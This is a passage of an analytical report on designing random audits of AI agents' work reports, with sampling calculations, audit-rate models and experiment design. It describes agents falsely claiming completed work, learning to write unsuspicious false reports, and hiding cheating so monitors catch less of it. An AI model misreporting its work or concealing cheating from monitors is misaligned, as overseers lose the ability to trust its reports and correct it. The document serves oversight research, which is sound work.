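Suppose a quick check takes ten minutes and detects 40 percent of false reports, while a deep check takes thirty minutes and detects 90 percent. If 5 percent of reports are false, an auditor needs 149 quick checks (25 hours) or 66 deep ones (33 hours) for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The quick check does better because it takes a third of the time and detects almost half as many false reports.

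An average detection rate can be misleading, though, because the same check may catch some problems and miss others. Indonesia's auditors were good at finding missing receipts but poor at noticing thin layers of rock. Similarly, a quick look at an agent's test results may catch a false claim about the tests but not one about which files the agent read. Repeating a quick check doesn't help if it can't detect the problem, so a few checks, chosen at random, should be deep.

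A program that uses little compute can also decide which transcripts get a full review. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests this on agents that behave unsafely. A full audit by a language model took 1,215 requests to the model, detected 81.5 percent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of the safe ones. With such a program deciding when to call the model, the audit took 347 requests, detected 72.8 percent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of the safe ones.

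Some of those detections happened to depend on the model provider's safety rules. The provider refused 15 of the 347 requests on safety grounds, nearly all of them about unsafe runs, and the audit treated refusals as a warning sign. Without the refusals, the filtered audit might have detected as few as 55.6 percent of the unsafe runs. A developer who switched to a provider with different safety rules could lose those detections without noticing.

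### A minimum rate for every report

If auditors look only at suspicious reports, an agent can learn to write reports that don't look suspicious. Checking a minimum share of all reports at random prevents this, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a small share was enough to restore nearly all truthful ratings. They point out that this doesn't require a larger budget, because the overseer can take the random checks out of the existing total.

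Auditing a fixed share at random also makes the amount of auditing predictable. Wang and colleagues set their targeted audits to cover 5 percent of answers, but as the model changed during training, more answers met the criterion for an audit and the share audited rose to 8.2 percent.

Checks beyond the minimum should go to reports where a lie would do the most damage or benefit the agent the most. If a report alone can trigger a release or a security approval, someone should check it every time.

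#### How much more to check the most rewarding claims

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study this mathematically in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, for cases such as welfare claims, where applicants may misstate what they own. In their model, each possible report brings a known payment. The overseer announces how likely each kind of report is to be audited, and an audit always exposes a lie.

Applied to AI agents, the model might have three possible reports: that the task failed, that it is partly done, and that it is complete. Say that these are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, and that a caught lie costs it 4 if it claimed partial success and 5 if it claimed completion. An agent that has failed can get 1 by admitting it. To make lying worth no more than that, the overseer must audit a report worth *r*, with penalty *P*, with a probability of at least

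(*r* − 1) / *P*.

That means auditing 25 percent of claims of partial success and 40 percent of claims of completion. Reports of failure need no audits, because nobody gains by falsely reporting failure. These rates follow from the same deterrence condition, with *P* replacing *G* + *L* and detection assumed to be perfect. If checks detected only half of the lies but never penalised an honest report, both rates would double. Das and colleagues leave imperfect checks to future work.

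Das and colleagues advise auditing the most rewarding claims most often, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that such auditing encourages a model to leave things out. The results differ because honest claims are rewarded differently. In Das and colleagues' model, stronger claims bring larger payments and audits don't penalize honest ones. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, claims earned nothing and even honest ones lost points when the verifier's measurements were noisy, so claiming less was safer. AI agents could face either situation, so an overseer should check claims of completion more often but still check everything else at some minimum rate.

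#### Should the rates respond to the reports?

Das and colleagues prove that, in their model, auditing more on days when suspiciously many agents claim completion has no advantage over well-chosen fixed audit rates. Fixed rates can differ between kinds of report, but they don't depend on how many agents file each kind. Agents respond only to the rates they end up facing, so any pattern of reporting that is stable under adaptive rates is also stable under some set of fixed rates.

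The proof assumes that the overseer knows how common each true result is, and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. It also assumes many agents, none of which can change the overall pattern alone. AI agents may not fit that last assumption, since one update to a shared model can change thousands of reports at once. If the overseer doesn't know how common failures are, learning is another reason to adjust the rates. Das and colleagues give a procedure that tries different sets of rates and, over many rounds, does nearly as well on average as the best fixed set.

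Adaptive rates can also help when several reviewers assess the same work. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) shows that when students grade one another, basing the chance of a spot check on all the grades given to an assignment takes fewer checks than using a fixed rate. The result covers only the case of two possible grades, and the designer must know in advance how common each is. Still, it suggests that if two judge models have read the same report, their verdicts could help decide whether a person should read it too.

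#### When the budget is too small

With too few audits, no way of distributing them will work. Suppose all 1,000 agents in the example above claim completion. An agent whose work is only partly done gains 1 by claiming completion too and risks a penalty of 5, so it will make the claim unless its chance of being audited is above 20 percent. With 200 audits or fewer, therefore, no agent has a reason to stop claiming completion. Higher penalties would reduce the number of audits needed.

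Preventing every lie may not be worthwhile. In some of the researchers' simulations, the best policy allowed some lying because preventing it would have cost more than the lies did. A developer might reasonably tolerate a wrong count of to-do items, but not a false security approval.

### Announce the checks but hide the draw

Chile's fish vendors and Puerto Rico's mayors took advantage of knowing when inspectors would come. *Blindfold* (2026) applies this lesson to AI agents by requiring that the random draw stay secret until the agent has committed to its work. It cites Gans and Holden's result that random oversight deters a calculating agent only if the agent can't learn about the draw before it acts. Chen and colleagues showed that hidden tests can expose misaligned models as well as restrain them.

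The simplest way to keep the draw secret is to make it after the report arrives. If the overseer chooses sessions in advance, extra logging or a slower tool could reveal which ones will be audited. But a late draw requires the overseer to save the transcript and final files of every session, since any of them could be chosen.

The case for telling the agent the exact rate is weaker. Notices about reviewers reduced cheating in Ghosh's coding tasks, but a plain rule against the specific cheat worked at least as well. An agent told that the rate is low might also conclude that it will probably get away with a false report. Until someone tests this on work reports, the instructions could mention only that checks are random and ask the agent to list what it did not do. The company that supplies the agent should know the rate, since it has contracts and customers to lose.

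### Who checks the checker

The checker's own work needs random backchecks, as the auditors' work did in Gujarat. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes software that organises such checks for courses where students grade each other's work. The instructor chooses how many assignments to spot-check, and by default the software picks them at random. A teaching assistant regrades each one and marks the students' reviews of it out of ten. Assistants can also add checks, for example where reviewers disagree.

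A cheaper method, which economists call peer prediction, rewards checkers for agreeing with one another. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) compares adding a limited number of trusted checks to a peer-prediction scheme with relying on those checks alone and giving every unchecked review the same reward. It finds that the second approach works better. Reviewers can agree without doing the work if they all rely on the same easy clue, such as confident wording. AI judges already tend to make the same mistakes, so rewarding them for agreeing looks especially risky.

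If the checker is a model in training, the overseer should fix the minimum checking rate in software. Otherwise, the checker could respond to harsher penalties by checking less, as in the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues derived.

### What follows a finding

The first response to a false report is to correct the work and tell anyone who relied on it. The next is to check the same model's other reports for the same fault, because whatever caused it may have affected them too.

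Penalising the model in training is riskier. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows mathematically that a penalty can replace open cheating with concealed cheating on tasks the agent isn't confident it can solve, unless the training monitor rarely misses concealed cheating. The agent benefits from hiding its cheating whenever doing so is less of a burden than the penalty it avoids.

Suppose the penalty for detected cheating is 4, and a monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but 30 percent of concealed cheating. Hiding lowers the average penalty by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so an agent will hide its cheating if doing so reduces its reward by less than that. If it cheats on 100 tasks and hides it each time, the monitor flags 30 of them instead of 90. Cheating appears to the developer to have fallen by two-thirds, although the agent cheats as often as before. If the monitor caught 80 percent of concealed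 cheating, hiding would lower the average penalty by only 0.4.

*Fixed or just hidden?* compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to a drug, which doctors can slow by combining treatments. It also finds that halving the rate of concealed cheating at least doubles the audit needed to detect it, much as the sampling formula implies. A developer should therefore keep some checks entirely separate from training. If the training monitor flags fewer reports but the separate checks find as many false ones as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the monitor.

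### Making an admission worth more than a hidden gap

*Fixed or just hidden?* suggests rewarding agents for reporting problems where a penalty is unavoidable. In the model of Das and colleagues, such a reward reduces how often the overseer has to audit. In the earlier example, admitting failure was worth 1 to the agent, and the overseer had to audit 40 percent of claims of completion. If admitting failure were worth 1.5, that rate would be (3 − 1.5)/5, or 30 percent. The rate for claims of partial success would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent.

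In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the training reduced undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 percent. Across 15 environments that differed from those in training, it worked better than monitoring by a separate model of similar ability. Agents trained to report misbehaviour they had been told to commit also reported misbehaviour that nobody had requested. But an agent carrying out an attack usually has a clear act to report, unlike one that has lost track of which files it read.

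The reward for admitting failure must stay below the reward for finishing the job, or agents will give up too early. They might also protect themselves by qualifying every claim. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this with three reports of the same work, one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate one should get the best score for reporting.

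In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting code. A good correction might keep the claim for the other six places and say what was missing from the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid a false statement, but it would hide work the agent had done.

### A thousand reports a day

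Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a day and 370 contain something false, about the share that Yang and colleagues found. Suppose also that an automatic checker reads them all, catches 90 percent of the false reports, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

The checker then flags 365 reports, of which 333 are false and about 32 are honest. It does not flag the other 635, of which 37 (5.8 percent) are false. If people check 50 of those 635 at random and always recognise a false report, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the checker missed.

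FaithDetector's actual figures can replace the assumed ones, but they apply to single claims. It caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims and flagged 2.2 percent of faithful ones. A false report often contains several false claims, so the checker has several chances to catch it. If its errors are independent, FaithDetector would catch about 94 percent of false reports and flag 13 percent of honest reports with six claims. But a checker that misses one false claim in a report may well miss the next, so 94 percent is probably too high.

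The table compares these and other assumptions. It assumes a person needs ten minutes to review a flagged report, since the checker has pointed to the problem, and twenty minutes for each of the 50 random checks. These times are guesses that a company should replace with its own.

| Assumptions | Reports flagged | False reports missed | Chance that 50 checks find a miss | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
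| 370 false; checker catches 90% and flags 5% of honest reports | 365 | 37 | 95% | 77 |
| The same, but people recognise only half of the false reports | 365 | 37 | 77% | 77 |
| 370 false; FaithDetector's accuracy, converted to whole reports | 430 | 20 | 84% | 88 |
| 370 false; checker catches 60% and flags 5% of honest reports | 254 | 148 | Over 99% | 59 |
| 20 false; checker catches 90% and flags 5% of honest reports | 67 | 2 | 10% | 28 |

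Reading all 1,000 reports at twenty minutes each would take 333 hours. The checker cuts this to 77 hours, but that is still a day's work for about ten people, most of it spent on flagged reports. To reduce it, the company could first return each flagged report to the agent and ask for a correction or for the record that proves the claim. A program could confirm some of the answers, and people would review only the rest. An answer that only explains the claim again should not clear the flag.

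In the cases with 370 false reports, the weakest checker looks cheapest because it flags the fewest reports. The random checks reveal its weakness almost immediately, which is a good reason not to cut them first when money is short.

A single day's checks give only a rough estimate of the checker's detection rate. In the first scenario, people would typically find three false reports among the 50 they check. That result is consistent with the checker missing anywhere from 8 to 105 false reports that day, or a detection rate between 76 and 98 percent. After twenty days and 1,000 checks, the range would narrow to roughly 88 to 92 percent.

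Pooling the days matters even more when false reports are rare. In the last scenario, a day's 50 checks will usually find nothing, which is little evidence that the checker is working. At 50 checks a day, it would take 28 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding a miss.

### How to test the regime itself

A company could test whether its spot checks reduce false reports by running a randomised experiment like those economists have run on officials.

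The company could randomly assign agent sessions to audit rates of 0, 5, 25 and 100 percent. Olken compared only two rates, so the 5 and 25 percent groups would help show whether checking a modest share of sessions achieves most of the benefit. Results differ widely between kinds of task, so it should randomize separately within each kind, such as file reviews and bug fixes.

Whether to assign audit rates to sessions, teams or copies of the model depends on how the audits are supposed to work. If the agent only reads a notice in its instructions and keeps no memory, each session can have its own rate. If agents share a memory or the audits change how staff give instructions, whole teams should have the same rate. If the findings are used in training and all the agents use the same model, assigning different rates to sessions or teams won't work, because the control group's model will change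 too. The company would then have to train separate copies, preferably several for each rate, since two training runs can differ by chance.

A notice about audits may work by reminding the agent of a rule, so one extra group should receive only a request for an accurate report. Another should be audited without being told. Those audits can correct the work but can't deter an agent that doesn't know about them.

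#### Measuring the truth separately

The audits' own findings can't be used as the outcome measure, so the company needs a second team, like Olken's engineers, to examine a random sample of reports from every group in equal depth.

That team should not know which group a report came from, and neither the agents nor the auditors should know which reports the team will examine. The team should work from the transcript and files saved when the agent finished, before any auditor made corrections, and should never share its results with the training team during the experiment. The experiment should also test the team's accuracy, for example with a few planted false reports.

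Besides false claims, the team should count admitted gaps, needless caution and unfinished work. An audit that makes reports more honest but leads agents to abandon difficult tasks may not be worthwhile. The team should also look at claims that the audits don't cover, because misreporting may shift there. Olken found that officials' relatives got more jobs on audited roads.

#### How many reports it takes

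To compare two audit rates, let *p*₁ be the share of false reports in one group and *p*₂ the share expected in the other. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

reports. Detecting a fall from 37 to 30 percent takes about 710 reports in each group, or 473 hours of checking for both at twenty minutes a report. A fall from 5 to 4 percent takes about 6,700 in each group.

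These numbers assume that each session is randomly assigned separately. Reports from the same team tend to be alike, so assigning whole teams requires more reports. If each team supplies 50 reports and the correlation between reports within a team is 0.05, the required number of reports is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The first comparison then needs about 2,450 reports from 49 teams in each group.

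The experiment should last long enough for agents with memory, and the people who instruct them, to learn how the audits work. In Chile, vendors found ways around a predictable inspector within a few weeks. Because a new model can suddenly change the results, the company should keep a small group of sessions unaudited after the experiment ends and have the second team keep sampling reports from both audited and unaudited sessions.
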